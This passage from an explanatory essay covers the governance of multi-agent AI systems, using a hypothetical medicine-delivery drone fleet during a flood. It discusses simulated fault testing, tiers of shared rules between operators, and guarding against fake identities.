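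The operator of an AI fleet can also rehearse far more often than a human agency can. US agencies test many of their continuity plans once a year, and at that rate 3,000 tests of a plan would take 3,000 years. An operator could simulate that many outages in a night. If none of them broke an invariant, the operator could be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.1% (3 ÷ 3,000).

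That confidence applies only to outages like the ones in the simulation. Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole system with deliberate faults, such as missing agents, late replies and contradictory results, because agents that are safe individually may still fail together. They also warn of a wide gap between simplified simulations and real use. Testing language-model teams can be expensive because the same starting point may lead to different results each time.

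### One operator, several operators or no common authority

Reid and colleagues sort systems into three tiers by the rules their agents share. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations accept a shared set of rules. In the third, agents meet in an open environment, such as the public internet, where no central authority governs them all. Polycentric governance appears only in the third tier, where agents and their operators can build trust by voluntarily adopting common standards.

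The drone fleet belongs in the first tier. Its operator can require standard message formats, keep full logs and set limits on every drone without persuading anyone else. The operator can't use this control while it is out of contact, but the drones still follow rules it wrote, so they don't become independent units like the cities Vincent Ostrom studied.

A fleet may leave the first tier without its operator noticing. If a clinic starts ordering medicine through its own AI assistant, the drones are dealing with an agent that their operator doesn't govern. Reid and colleagues advise treating unknown agents as untrustworthy by default, however cooperative they seem. Operators can either limit their agents to narrow tasks or use shared systems for checking identities and reputations, though these systems are still mostly immature.

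Identity matters because one party can pretend to be many. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, according to Reid and colleagues. If a fleet gave each new account a share of the medicine, someone could claim extra doses by inventing ten clinics. The operator should register the real clinics before the flood, and the drones should not accept new ones until they can check who is behind them.

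The human comparison fits better when two companies' drones have to share the corridor. Neither company can command the other's fleet, so they must agree on a timetable, a way to settle disputes and a rule for what happens if either coordinator fails. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations in this position test their agents together, because neither can accurately simulate the other's agents. The two companies would need to do this before the flood, while their staff can still meet and change the rules.
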